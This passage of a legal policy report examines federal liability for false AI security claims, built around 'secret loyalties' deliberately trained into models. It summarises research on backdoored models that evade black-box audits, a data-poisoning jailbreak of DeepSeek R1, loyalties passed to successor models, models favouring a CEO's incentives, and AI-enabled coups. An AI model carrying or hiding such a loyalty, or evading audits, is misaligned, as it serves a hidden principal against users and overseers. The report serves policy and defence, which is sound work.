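# Personal Liability of Executives and Engineers for False Security Representations

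## Who signs, who builds and who could hide a loyalty in an AI system

American law lets the government punish individuals, as well as companies, for false claims about a product's security. Prosecutors can charge an executive who tells a federal agency that a cloud service meets a security standard, knowing that it does not. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, can sue an executive who misleads investors about the company's defences. Engineers and middle managers who supply the false facts can fall under the same rules, most of which are older than the software industry.

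The forms of personal liability in this report all attach to a statement. A *security representation* is any claim about how a product is protected or built that a customer, regulator or investor may rely on. It is often an *attestation*, a signed statement that the company followed certain practices or that certain facts are true. The *signer* is the person who signs or submits the claim on the company's behalf.

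With AI systems, though, the most serious harm may come from something a person builds and never mentions. Someone with access to a widely used model (the *implanter*) could train it to work secretly for a particular person or government. The implanter may never sign anything, and the signer may not know about the implant. A law against lying may then apply to neither of them, because the implanter did not lie to the government and the signer believed the claim.

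It is also unclear whether building a hidden loyalty into an AI system is a crime in itself. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI models, say that the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved. They expect prosecutors to bring other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute. As far as they know, no court has ruled on whether that statute covers an employee who subverts a model using access the employer granted.

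### What a secret loyalty is

A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group against the interests of its users or owner. Kwon and colleagues, in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026), call the beneficiary the principal. Their definition requires that someone intentionally caused the model to advance the principal's interests, and that the operators, auditors and users do not know. The abstract of their conference paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, gives a hostile state and an AI company executive as possible principals. The person who implants the loyalty can be the principal, but an engineer might also build in a loyalty to a foreign government.

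Such loyalties vary in complexity. A simple one might make a model insert one particular flaw into the code it is writing when it receives a password. In more complex cases, the model checks every conversation for a chance to help its principal and chooses for itself what to do.

The word "deliberately" matters legally because nobody can be charged with implanting a loyalty that arose by accident. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a related tendency in eight frontier models asked to recommend investments for a fictional company. Over 5,757 trials, the models tended to favour the personal incentives of the chief executive supervising them, even at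 the company's expense, though nobody had trained them to. Neither case meets the definition, but someone who did implant a loyalty could cite such cases to claim it was accidental, since deliberate and accidental loyalties may look much the same from outside.

The concern about power comes largely from a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) summarises the report as identifying secret loyalties to the leaders of institutions as a key risk factor for such coups. Anyone seizing power has so far needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse, but AI systems that had taken over their work and were secretly loyal to one person would not refuse.

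Banerjee's essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) argues that once AI systems train their own successors, a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty to each new generation without further help from the attacker. Its best strategy would be to behave well for a long time first. Banerjee still thinks secret loyalties are easier to defend against than goals a model picks up by accident, partly because there are few plausible principals. The essay's rough guess is about 25 high-priority ones, or 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if every insider with access to training infrastructure is counted. Its stated aim is deterrence, which it says requires a credible chance of detection and a credible response. Personal liability is one possible response.

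### Five kinds of implanter

Outsiders can tamper with a model to some extent. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted a way past the safety guardrails of R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, by placing malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train it. But an outsider cannot control which data survives filtering, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that such an indirect method could produce a sophisticated loyalty. An attacker can tamper more precisely during post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour with smaller and mostly private datasets, but this usually takes someone inside. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* also lists a misaligned AI system, acting alone or with people, as a possible attacker. The five kinds of attacker below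 are all human, and each either works inside the developer or can command someone who does.

An owner or chief executive is best placed to hide a loyalty in an AI system. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and pressure the people who would review it. But an owner or chief executive may lack the skill or time to do the training, and would then need a trusted subordinate or an AI system able to do the research. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expects the AI system to be the usual tool. Of the five, the chief executive is the most likely to sign something. The head of a public company personally certifies its periodic reports to the SEC, and may also sign for a government sale or choose who does. The law of false statements is most likely to apply here, because the person who signs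 can also be the person who implanted the loyalty.

A small group of senior staff could hide a loyalty in an AI system without the chief executive's involvement. Technical leads have direct access to the training infrastructure and to "helpful-only" models, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If the group includes whoever runs security monitoring, it also controls the records. One member might well be a signer, most plausibly the chief information security officer (CISO). The others would normally sign nothing that goes outside the company, although the signed claim might rest on facts they supplied.

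The lone engineer is in almost the opposite position to the chief executive, with direct access to the data, the training pipeline and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) but very little visibility. How much one engineer could do is uncertain. Banerjee thinks that installing a loyalty will probably be too hard for an individual researcher without a lot of help from AI. Engineers rarely sign representations to customers or investors. They write internal documents, such as tickets, review approvals and answers to a compliance team's questions.

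An infiltrator working for a foreign state may have the same job and access. Banerjee expects several states to have covert insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated. An intelligence service might instead steal an engineer's credentials. The infiltrator signs no more than any other engineer does, unless the job requires a security clearance, in which case the application form is itself a statement to the government.

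Finally, a government official could order the work. Banerjee's list of principals includes senior officials in the United States and allied governments who might misuse a loyal system. An official doesn't need access to the pipeline, only enough leverage over the company, through contracts, legal authority or private pressure, to make someone with access comply. Officials don't sign the vendor's security claims, but their government receives them, so part of that government may already know a claim is false when it arrives.

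### One claim, from engineer to buyer

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to sell a coding model to a federal agency, which asks how the company guards its training data. The company's answer, which passes through several people before it reaches the agency, is that only authorised staff can alter the data and that the company logs and reviews every change.

The claim starts with an engineer, who answers a questionnaire from the compliance team. An engineer who is an implanter can lie at this stage, for example by writing that a colleague reviewed a batch of data that no colleague saw. A manager then condenses the answers from several teams into a paragraph. The manager shortens "nearly every change" to "every change", perhaps in haste, or perhaps to avoid disclosing that logging failed for two weeks in March. The paragraph goes to the signer with a few supporting documents. The signer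 may know about the logging failure, may have heard a rumour and decided not to ask, or may believe the whole paragraph.

The agency reads the claim and buys the system. Under most fraud laws, a falsehood counts only if it is *material*, meaning capable of influencing the decision it was addressed to, and this one plainly is. A statement can also become inaccurate after it is signed, because developers keep updating their models. What was accurate in January can be wrong by June, even if nobody has changed the form.

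A signer deceived by someone further down the chain is an *innocent intermediary*, someone who makes a false statement in good faith. Asking for tests might not have protected such a signer. Lamerton and Roger trained open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters to encourage users with extreme views to commit harmful acts that would favour one politician, and otherwise to act as ordinary assistants. The models showed this loyalty in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most one in 40 similar conversations without the trigger.

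Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of exposing the secret loyalty using only text prompts. None worked on any model until the auditor knew which politician to ask about, and an automated auditing agent did no better without that knowledge. Even when the auditor knew the politician, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in only 10 to 17% of attempts on the three main models.

These were small models with a narrow loyalty, and the auditors could not inspect their internals. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data did succeed in picking out poisoned examples, even when they made up a small share of the data, though it became less precise as that share fell. So the evidence a signer would need is in the training data, which is also where someone implanting a loyalty is most likely to be working.

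In one version of the scenario, nobody lies. The engineer was authorised to alter the data, the company logged the change, and a reviewer examined it but missed its effect. The agency now has a disloyal model, but the statement it was given is true. A law about false statements would apply only if the signer had claimed more, for instance that the model contained no hidden loyalty, and few signers could honestly claim that.

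### The legal vocabulary

Liability can be criminal, civil or administrative. In a criminal case, the Justice Department must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a convicted person can go to prison. A civil case usually seeks money, and the plaintiff need only show that its claims are more likely true than not. The government can sue, and private parties can sue on its behalf under the False Claims Act, the main civil law against defrauding the federal government. An agency can impose administrative liability without going to court. For example, it can *debar* a company or a person, which shuts them out of federal contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, allows debarment only to protect the government and never as punishment, though it may feel like punishment to someone whose career depends on government work.

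*Personal liability* falls on an individual and *corporate liability* on the company, and one act can produce both. Federal courts generally hold a company criminally responsible for what employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. An engineer who plants a loyalty to a foreign state is hardly acting for the company's benefit, so the company may well escape criminal liability for that act. Only individuals can go to prison, and shareholders bear the cost of a fine on the company. For debarment, the FAR's section 9.406-5, *Scope of debarment* (2026), lets an agency impute an employee's fraud to the contractor if it occurred in connection with the employee's duties on the contractor's behalf, or with the contractor's knowledge or approval. The agency may also impute the contractor's fraud to any individual who took part in it, knew of it, or had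 reason to know of it.

"Had reason to know" is a low standard, near the bottom of the scale of mental states used throughout this area of law. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021) lists four, from least to most culpable: negligence, recklessness, knowledge and purpose. A negligent signer never learns that the logs had gaps, although a reasonable person would have checked. Foster (2021) notes in *Mens Rea*, a Congressional Research Service study, that federal crimes seldom rest on negligence. A reckless signer has heard about the gaps and signs anyway. The Model Penal Code, as quoted in The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". A knowing signer is aware that the claim is false.

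*Scienter* is the guilty state of mind that fraud law requires, and the minimum level of culpability depends on the statute. For the False Claims Act, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023) confirmed that recklessness is enough and that scienter turns on what the defendant actually believed when submitting the claim. The Act requires no proof of a specific intent to defraud (U.S. Code, 2010). It also covers deliberate ignorance, as when the signer suspects a problem and tells staff not to send the audit. Criminal courts call a similar concept *conscious avoidance* and can treat it as knowledge.

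Wilfulness generally requires more than knowledge of the facts, though how much more is unsettled; Foster quotes a court calling the word "a chameleon". The law firm Arnold & Porter, explaining a statute on health-care kickbacks, says it means acting with a bad purpose to disobey or disregard the law, without necessarily knowing which law. A signer who knows that the claim is false and that lying to an agency is unlawful easily fits that description. The engineer who planted the loyalty acted on purpose, which is the most culpable state of mind, but fraud law considers the state of mind behind a false statement, and the engineer may not have made one.

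## What prosecutors must prove under the false-statement and procurement-fraud laws

Suppose the agency is ready to pay $40 million for the developer's coding model but first asks whether anyone else could control it. The signer answers in writing that no undisclosed party can steer the model. If an engineer has built in a secret loyalty, that answer is false, but whether the signer has committed a crime depends mostly on what the signer knew. Prosecutors could consider four federal offences: false statements, major fraud against the United States, wire fraud and obstruction of a federal audit.

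### False statements to the government

The broadest of these offences is in section 1001 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted "knowingly and willfully" in a matter within the jurisdiction of any branch of the federal government. They must also prove that the defendant used a trick, scheme or device to falsify or conceal a material fact, made a materially false, fictitious or fraudulent statement, or made or used a document while knowing that it contained such a statement. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or eight if the case involves terrorism or certain sexual offences.

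The Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Manual* lists five elements of a charge over a false statement or document: the defendant made the statement or used the document, it was false or fraudulent, it was material, the defendant acted knowingly and wilfully, and the statement or document concerned an activity within the jurisdiction of the agency that received it. An individual can be fined $250,000, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is more.

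The statement does not have to be sworn, written or legally required. A remark on a sales call can count, and so can a security paper the vendor volunteered. Perjury cases generally need more than one uncorroborated witness to prove the testimony was false, but one is enough under section 1001.

Concealment is harder to charge, because prosecutors must show that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the hidden fact. That duty can come from a statute, a regulation or a government form. A signer who says nothing about two weeks of missing logs commits the concealment offence only if one of these required the company to report the gap. An agency could create the duty with a form that requires vendors to list every known exception.

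Jurisdiction becomes a problem when a developer sells through another company, such as a cloud provider that holds the government contract. Several courts have applied section 1001 to false statements made to state, local or private bodies where federal money or regulation was involved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024). But in 2004 the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia held that the statute does not cover misleading a private company about that company's federal contract. The same lie to a cloud provider could thus be a crime in one part of the country but not in another.

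To act "willfully" under section 1001, a defendant must know that the conduct is unlawful in a general sense, but need not know that the matter is a federal one. Courts also look for an intent to deceive, but they do not require an intent to defraud, so a signer who lies only to avoid delaying a launch can still be guilty.

A false statement is material if it was capable of influencing the agency, and prosecutors need not show that anyone relied on it. The Congressional Research Service notes that a statement can be material even if the decision maker knew it was false. So if the implanter is an official at the agency, a signer who lies to the agency could not escape liability by pointing out that the official ordered the loyalty and knew the truth.

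### Claims that mislead without being false

A vendor's lawyers usually try to make its security claims literally true, even if the claims would mislead a reader. The law on such claims shifted slightly in March 2025, in a case about bank loans. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from one bank in three loans, the first for $110,000. After the bank failed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) took over collecting the debt. When its loan servicer sent an invoice for about $269,000, including interest, Thompson called to dispute the figure and said he had borrowed $110,000.

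A jury convicted Thompson under section 1014, a neighbouring statute that punishes "any false statement" made to influence the FDIC's action on a loan. Two lower courts upheld the verdict without deciding whether his words were false, because they thought misleading words were enough. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a misleading statement can be true, and that Congress wrote "false or misleading" in many other statutes when it wanted to cover both. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether a reasonable jury could find Thompson's statements false.

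The ruling protects less than it may seem to, because context helps determine whether a statement is false. Justice Alito gave the example of a child who eats all twelve cookies on a plate and, when her mother asks whether she ate them all, says she ate three. She did eat three, but in context she is claiming to have eaten only three, which is false. According to the Supreme Court's *Patrick D. Thompson v. United States* (2025), Thompson's lawyer conceded at oral argument that his client's statement would have been false if he had said he "only" borrowed $110,000.

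*Thompson*'s effect on section 1001 is less clear, because that section covers "fraudulent" statements as well as false ones. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a witness does not commit perjury by giving a literally true but misleading answer, because the questioner can follow up. A footnote distinguished fraud, because there the speaker generally chooses and arranges the facts. A vendor does the same when it writes its own security description, so prosecutors can argue that section 1001 covers carefully worded half-truths.

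Appeals courts have nonetheless allowed the literal-truth defence in section 1001 cases, but only where the statement was undisputedly true. The Department of Justice manual describes a woman who truthfully denied convictions for several listed offences, although she had been convicted of a similar one. An appeals court reversed her section 1001 conviction. Another court rejected the defence when a man who was shown a photograph of his sister identified her by an alias. The tax lawyer Jack Townsend, in Federal Tax Crimes' *Can Misleading but True Statements Be Prosecuted as Criminally False Statements* (2025), suspects that *Thompson* makes the defence "at least marginally more palatable" under section 1001. The change is probably only marginal, since the defence was already available.

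Whether a misleading security claim can be prosecuted depends heavily on whether the developer volunteered it or gave it in answer to a question. If the developer volunteers that an outside firm tested the model for hidden behaviour, the statement is true even if the firm had two days and could only type prompts. The agency may well imagine a more thorough test, but the claim would be hard to prosecute as a false statement. If the agency instead asks how many people can alter the training data, and the signer writes "five" when the number is fifty, the answer is false in context, even though five people can alter it. An agency that asks narrow, factual questions therefore gets answers that prosecutors can use later.

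*Thompson* may narrow the fraud statutes less than some lawyers expect. The law firm Cadwalader, for example, predicts in *Supreme Court Excludes “Misleading” Statements from False Statement Liability* (2025) that courts will change the common jury instruction that half-truths count as false statements in wire-fraud cases. But *Thompson* was based on a statute that used only the word "false", while the wire-fraud statute also covers "fraudulent" representations, and common-law fraud has long included half-truths.

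### Major fraud against the United States

A single false statement can violate section 1001, but section 1031 requires a scheme. The U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly carry out, or try to carry out, a scheme intended to defraud the United States or to obtain money or property by false or fraudulent pretences. In a procurement case, the defendant can be a prime contractor, a subcontractor or a supplier. Congress created the offence in 1988 for procurement alone, and the Department of Justice's *Major Fraud Against the U.S.* preserves that wording. In 2009, after the financial crisis, Congress added grants, loans and other federal assistance.

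The contract, or "any constituent part" of it, must be worth at least $1 million. Courts have disagreed about which contract to measure. In *United States v. Nadi* (1993), a federal appeals court in New York looked at the value of the specific contract on which the fraud was based. In *United States v. Brooks* (1997), another appeals court held that a small supplier could be guilty if the prime contract above it reached $1 million. Both decisions came before Congress reworded the section in 2009. The disagreement could decide the case of a data supplier that lied about its staff and was paid $300,000 out of a developer's $40 million contract.

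The maximum prison sentence is ten years, twice that for an ordinary false statement. The fine is up to $1 million, or up to $5 million if the government's gross loss or a defendant's gross gain is at least $500,000, or if the offence involves a conscious or reckless risk of serious injury. Fines under the section cannot exceed $10 million in one prosecution, even with several counts. But the court may use the general sentencing rule, which allows a fine of twice the gross gain or loss and could lead to a much larger fine for a large contract.

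Prosecutors have seven years to bring the charge, compared with five for most federal crimes. The period generally starts when the offence is committed, not when someone discovers it. The two extra years could help in cases involving a model with a secret loyalty, though such a model might behave well for longer than seven years.

Section 1031 also encourages informants by letting the Attorney General, in special circumstances, pay up to $250,000 to someone who supplies information about a possible prosecution. The decision is entirely discretionary, and nobody can challenge a refusal in court. Government employees cannot be paid for information they supply as part of their jobs, and people who pass on public information are generally excluded too. Informants must have told their employer first, unless a court finds they had a good reason not to. An engineer's suspicion that the chief executive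 ordered the implant would seem to be a good reason.

An employee who suffers retaliation for helping with a prosecution can sue for reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and other losses, including legal costs. Someone who took part in the fraud can get neither the payment nor the protection. That is fair, but it excludes the person likely to know most about a secret loyalty, an engineer who helped build it and now regrets it. That engineer would have to bargain with prosecutors for leniency instead. A colleague who noticed something odd in the training data is much better placed to use these provisions.

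### Wire fraud and lies that win a contract

Wire fraud under section 1343 has no minimum contract value and normally carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove a scheme to obtain money or property by false or fraudulent pretences, and the use of interstate communications to carry it out. An emailed bid usually satisfies the second requirement. Courts have found it harder to decide whether lying to a customer is fraud when the customer then gets a product worth the price.

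The Supreme Court's *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025) settled that question in the government's favour. Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for a painting company that bid for work on a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. Pennsylvania's transport department required bidders to give part of the work to a disadvantaged business, and Kousisis said the company would buy about $6.4 million of supplies from one. But that business supplied no paint. It earned about $170,000 by passing invoices and cheques between the painting company and the real suppliers.

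The painting was satisfactory, and the company made a gross profit of more than $20 million. Kousisis argued that the state had received what it paid for, so there was no scheme to take its property. The Court upheld the convictions. Under the fraudulent-inducement theory, a person commits fraud by using a material lie to get a victim to hand over money under a contract, even without intending to leave the victim worse off. Justice Barrett pointed out that the statute does not mention economic loss, and that someone can "obtain" money while giving something of equal value in return. Kousisis received nearly six years in prison.

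All nine justices agreed that the convictions should stand, but they disagreed about how far the theory goes. According to the legal journalist Amy Howe, Justice Gorsuch warned that it could turn prosecutors and courts into "morality police" who punish harmless lies. Justice Sotomayor accepted that delivering something materially different from what was promised is fraud even if it is worth as much, but would have gone no further. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) identifies the victim's injury as having spent money in reliance on lies.

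A lie about security fits the theory well. After *Kousisis*, the developer could not defend itself by producing benchmark scores to show that the coding model did excellent work for the agency and was worth the price. The agency paid for a model that no undisclosed party could steer and did not receive one. Even Justice Sotomayor's narrower view would probably cover this, because the lie concerns the product itself.

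But the Court kept two limits. The first is that money or property must be an object of the scheme, not merely a by-product. Tricking a government into issuing a gaming licence, for example, is not property fraud. A lie told to FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses cloud services' security and authorises them for government use, might be similar if the vendor wanted only the authorisation. Vendors usually want it in order to sell, so prosecutors could often show that money was an object. They would have more trouble with an infiltrator who wanted a foreign government to have influence over the agency and did not care what the agency paid. Such an employee might not violate the wire-fraud statute even if they planned the whole deception.

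Section 1031 might fill this gap, because one form of the offence requires an intent "to defraud the United States" and does not mention money. In *Kousisis* the Court noted that the separate crime of conspiring to defraud the United States is not limited to schemes for money or property. However, the Court has read similar alternatives in the wire-fraud statute together, so that the money requirement applies to both. A prosecutor could not be sure which approach a court would take to section 1031.

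The other limit is materiality, but the Court did not decide the exact test for it in fraud cases. The defendants favoured a traditional test, under which a lie is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, or if the speaker knew or should have known that the recipient would. The government proposed a stricter test, under which a lie is material only if it went to the "very essence" of the bargain. The two sides had unusually reversed roles, which may cause prosecutors trouble in later cases.

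Justice Thomas, who joined the majority, doubted that the lie in *Kousisis* would be material under the stricter test, because the contracts were for repairing bridges and who supplied the paint had no effect on the repairs. He also noted that a requirement's immateriality is strongly suggested when the government regularly pays despite knowing that the requirement has been broken. A false claim that nobody else controls a coding model would probably be material under either test. A false claim about how long the developer keeps its logs is more doubtful, especially if the agency knew that other vendors had similar gaps and kept paying them. Prosecutors could still charge the lie about logs under section 1001, whose "capable of influencing" test is easier to meet.

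### Deceiving the auditors

Section 1516 punishes anyone who tries to influence, obstruct or impede a federal auditor with intent to deceive or defraud the United States. The audit must concern a person, organisation or programme that receives more than $100,000 in federal money in a year. The maximum sentence is five years. "Auditor" includes people hired on contract to carry out audits or quality-assurance inspections for the government, but it is less clear that it includes an assessor the vendor hires.

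This charge also covers conduct that involves no false statement. A manager who deletes training logs the night before an inspection, or moves a suspicious dataset to a server that the inspectors will not see, has tried to impede the audit even if nobody asks about it. The attempt is enough, even if it does not fool the auditors. Prosecutors combined this charge with major fraud and wire fraud in their 2025 case against Danielle Hillmer, who managed a cloud product sold to the government.

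### Choosing not to know

All these offences require a guilty state of mind, but courts can treat a signer's deliberate ignorance as knowledge under the doctrine of conscious avoidance, also called wilful blindness. For section 1001, the Congressional Research Service says the government must show that the defendant "knew or elected not to know" that the statement was false. Judges generally instruct the jury on the doctrine when the defendant denies knowledge and the evidence suggests that the ignorance was deliberate.

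The leading definition of wilful blindness comes from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). The Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. In that case, a Hong Kong company copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB. The fryer had no American patent markings because SEB had made it for sale abroad. The company then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning that its design was a copy. The Court found that this was wilful blindness and treated it as knowledge. *Global-Tech* was a civil patent case, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law, and criminal courts have since used its test.

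The two requirements are meant to separate wilful blindness from recklessness. A wilfully blind signer thinks the claim is probably false and arranges not to find out, which goes beyond running a risk that it is false. Some courts have described the doctrine more loosely. One appeals court, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, treated a defendant who "consciously disregarded" the likely falsity of a statement as having known it was false, which sounds closer to recklessness. Justice Kennedy dissented in *Global-Tech*, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not extend a statute by treating it as knowledge.

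An opposing objection is that these rules reward signers for not asking questions. If two security chiefs sign the same false claim, one after asking the training team a hard question and getting a worrying answer, the other without asking at all, only the first has clearly committed a crime. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an executive to ask as little as possible. A company could also deliberately keep its signer ignorant by giving short briefings and having the compliance team pass on only its conclusions.

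The doctrine of conscious avoidance only partly answers this objection. It would cover an executive who suspected the truth and cancelled the test that would have confirmed it, but not one who never became suspicious, which is likely to be the usual case with secret loyalties. A signer may think there is a 5% chance that somebody has tampered with the model. That is alarming for a system that writes government code, but it falls far short of the first requirement of *Global-Tech*, a belief that tampering is highly probable. Prosecutors will rarely be able to prove such a belief unless there was a specific warning, such as an unexplained dataset or a complaint from an engineer.

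The False Claims Act would cover a reckless signer, but it carries no prison sentence. An agency can also change the signer's incentives by changing the statement, for example by requiring the signer to confirm having reviewed the training records. A signer who confirms this without looking at the records knows the statement is false.

### The $40 million answer, three ways

In a hypothetical case, the signer claims that no undisclosed party can steer the model, but an engineer has made it loyal to a foreign government.

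In the first version, the signer is the chief information security officer and knows about the loyalty. Section 1001 fits easily because the answer is false, the agency asked for it before deciding whether to buy, and the signer knew that lying to the government was illegal. If the signer also wanted to win the contract, major fraud and wire fraud fit too, and prosecutors would probably lead with those charges because they carry longer sentences. The contract is 40 times the threshold in section 1031. If a court counted the whole price as gain, the general sentencing rule would allow a fine of up to $80 million. The quality of the model's code is no defence after *Kousisis*. Prosecutors could charge audit obstruction only if the signer later tried to mislead or impede federal auditors.

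In the second version, an engineer tells the signer that someone has added an unexplained dataset and that the model now behaves strangely when given certain names. The signer concludes that someone has probably tampered with the model, cancels a test planned for the next day, and signs. Section 1001 fits best here, with conscious avoidance used to prove that the signer knew the claim was false. Major fraud and wire fraud are possible but harder to prove, because the jury must also find an intent to defraud. It might infer that intent from the cancelled test and the $40 million at stake.

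The criminal case would fail on slightly different facts. If the signer had heard a vague rumour, thought it probably wrong and not followed it up, that might be reckless, but it would not satisfy *Global-Tech*. The government's better option would then be a civil claim under the False Claims Act.

In the third version, the engineer hid the loyalty, the tests found nothing, and the signer believed the claim. None of the four offences fits the signer, although the answer was just as false and the agency is just as exposed. Prosecutors would have to pursue the engineer under the separate rule that treats anyone who causes another person to commit a prohibited act as having committed it themselves.

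To convict anyone for this answer, prosecutors would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the loyalty exists. That could be difficult, given how poorly Lamerton and Roger's auditors did when they didn't know whom to ask about. If the signer had instead written that the company had checked all the training data for tampering, when it had checked only a tenth, prosecutors could prove that false from the company's records, even if no one ever found a loyalty in the model.

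## How the law reaches an engineer who hides something from the person who signs

In the third version of the $40 million sale, the engineer who hid the loyalty never spoke to the agency, and the chief information security officer gave the false answer, believing it was true. Prosecutors could still charge the engineer under section 2(b) of the federal criminal code, which covers anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal crime if that person or someone else did it directly. The engineer would face the same punishment as someone who lied to the agency in person.

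### Causing someone else's false statement

Prosecutors must attach section 2(b) to another offence, here the false-statement offence in section 1001, because it is not a crime on its own. A reviser's note in the U.S. Code (2011) says the provision "removes all doubt" that a person is guilty if they use "an innocent agent or instrumentality" to carry out an indispensable part of a crime. Judges in the western states can use the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.2 Aiding and Abetting (18 U.S.C. § 2(b))* (2025), under which jurors may treat a defendant who causes an indispensable part of a crime as having committed that part.

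Most of the leading cases are about election money. Federal law limits how much a person can give to a candidate, and campaign treasurers must report the donors' names to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A donor who wants to exceed the limit or stay hidden can ask other people to write the cheques and then pay them back. The treasurer, unaware of this, reports the wrong names. The donor deceives the treasurer much as an engineer who hides something deceives the person who signs a security representation.

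Between 1984 and 1987, James Curran, a lawyer who also ran a Pennsylvania coal company, asked employees to write personal cheques to federal candidates and reimbursed them in cash. Judge Weis (1994), in *United States v. Curran*, explained that section 1001 did not cover Curran directly because he had filed no reports and had no duty of his own to tell the FEC anything. Section 2(b) could still make him liable, because it joins one person's guilty mind to another person's act, even if that other person is blameless. The appeals court in Philadelphia nevertheless ordered a new trial, because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that Curran himself had a duty to disclose.

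The appeals court in Washington faced a similar scheme in *United States v. Hsia* (1999). Prosecutors alleged that Maria Hsia, an immigration consultant and Democratic fundraiser, had arranged for nuns, monks and others connected with a Buddhist temple in California to make campaign donations that the temple reimbursed. The trial judge dismissed the false-statement counts because he thought that the link between Hsia and the campaigns' reports was too weak, and that the reports were literally true because the treasurers did not know who the real donors were.

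The appeals court disagreed on both points, according to the FEC's *USA v. Hsia*. It held that putting other people's names on the cheques was enough to cause the false reports. Although the law protected treasurers who made their best efforts, the court saw no sense in letting everyone else give them false information. A jury later convicted Hsia, and the D.C. Circuit (2001) rejected her challenge to the evidence.

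The ruling on literal truth matters for AI systems because the wording of a security statement can change whether it is false. If the signer tells the agency that no undisclosed party can steer the model, and a foreign government can, the answer is false even if the signer sincerely believes it. But a signer who writes "to the best of my knowledge, no undisclosed party can steer the model" arguably makes a true claim about only their own knowledge. The engineer's lawyer could then argue that the engineer did not cause a false statement. Lawyers like such qualifiers because they protect honest signers, but the qualifiers may also protect the person who deceived the signer.

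The facts closest to the engineer's are in *United States v. Smukler* (Judge Matey, 2021). Kenneth Smukler, a political consultant, ran a 2014 congressional campaign that spent general-election funds on the primary. After an opponent complained to the FEC, Smukler falsely told the campaign's lawyer that vendors had received the money in advance for general-election work and later refunded it. The lawyer repeated this account in a letter to the FEC, which dismissed the complaint.

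### What the engineer must have known

*Curran* and *Hsia* set different tests for the defendant's mental state. Under *Curran*, prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knew about the treasurers' duty to report, specifically intended to make them file an inaccurate report, and knew that this was unlawful. Weis borrowed the strict standard from *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a Supreme Court case about people who split up cash deposits to avoid bank reports. An ordinary person might split up deposits without suspecting that it was a crime, and Weis thought the same was true of giving money in someone else's name.

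Prosecutors had to prove less in *Hsia*. They had to show that the defendant knew the statements would be false and intentionally caused another person to make them, but not that she knew she was breaking the law.

The two courts have since moved closer together. In *Smukler*, the Philadelphia court kept *Curran*'s standard only for election cases that combine sections 2(b) and 1001. It overturned two of Smukler's convictions because the jury had not been instructed on that standard, and it upheld the others. For other crimes, the court uses a simpler test. The defendant must have the mental state that the underlying crime requires and must wilfully cause the innocent intermediary to commit the act.

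But *Hsia* is no longer reliable on whether the defendant must know that the conduct is unlawful, because section 1001 itself now requires that knowledge. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Willfully* traces the change to 2014, when the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, conceded an error in a case involving false statements about health care, and the Court threw out the judgment. Since section 2(b) requires the mental state of the underlying crime, the knowledge requirement should also apply to the engineer.

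The difference may not matter much in practice. In its brief opposing Supreme Court review in *Hsia v. United States* (Waxman, Robinson and Watson), the government pointed out that prosecutors had to show Hsia knew the reports were false. To do that, they would ordinarily have to show she knew that "contributor" on the form meant the true source of the money, which takes some knowledge of the law. An engineer who trains a model to serve a foreign government, and then lies to colleagues about the training data, will also struggle to convince a jury that they thought their conduct was lawful.

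A better defence is that the engineer was not thinking about the government. Curran tried this, testifying that he "was not focused on" the FEC. The trial judge had told the jurors that it did not matter whether Curran knew the information would reach a federal agency. Weis said this was correct for the agency's jurisdiction but wrong for guilt under section 2(b). Weis relied on an earlier case in which a man named Barel had caused bank employees to make false entries to cheat his wife. The court had reversed Barel's conviction because he did not specifically intend to make the bank fail in its legal duties.

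An engineer could similarly claim to have lied in the compliance questionnaire only to keep a manager from looking at the data, without knowing that the company was selling to the government. Outside election cases, the Philadelphia court no longer requires as much as *Curran* did, but even the *Hsia* test requires that the defendant intended someone else to make the false statement. The engineer's argument would be much weaker if the questionnaire named the agency at the top and stated that the company would rely on the answers in its bid.

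### Keeping quiet

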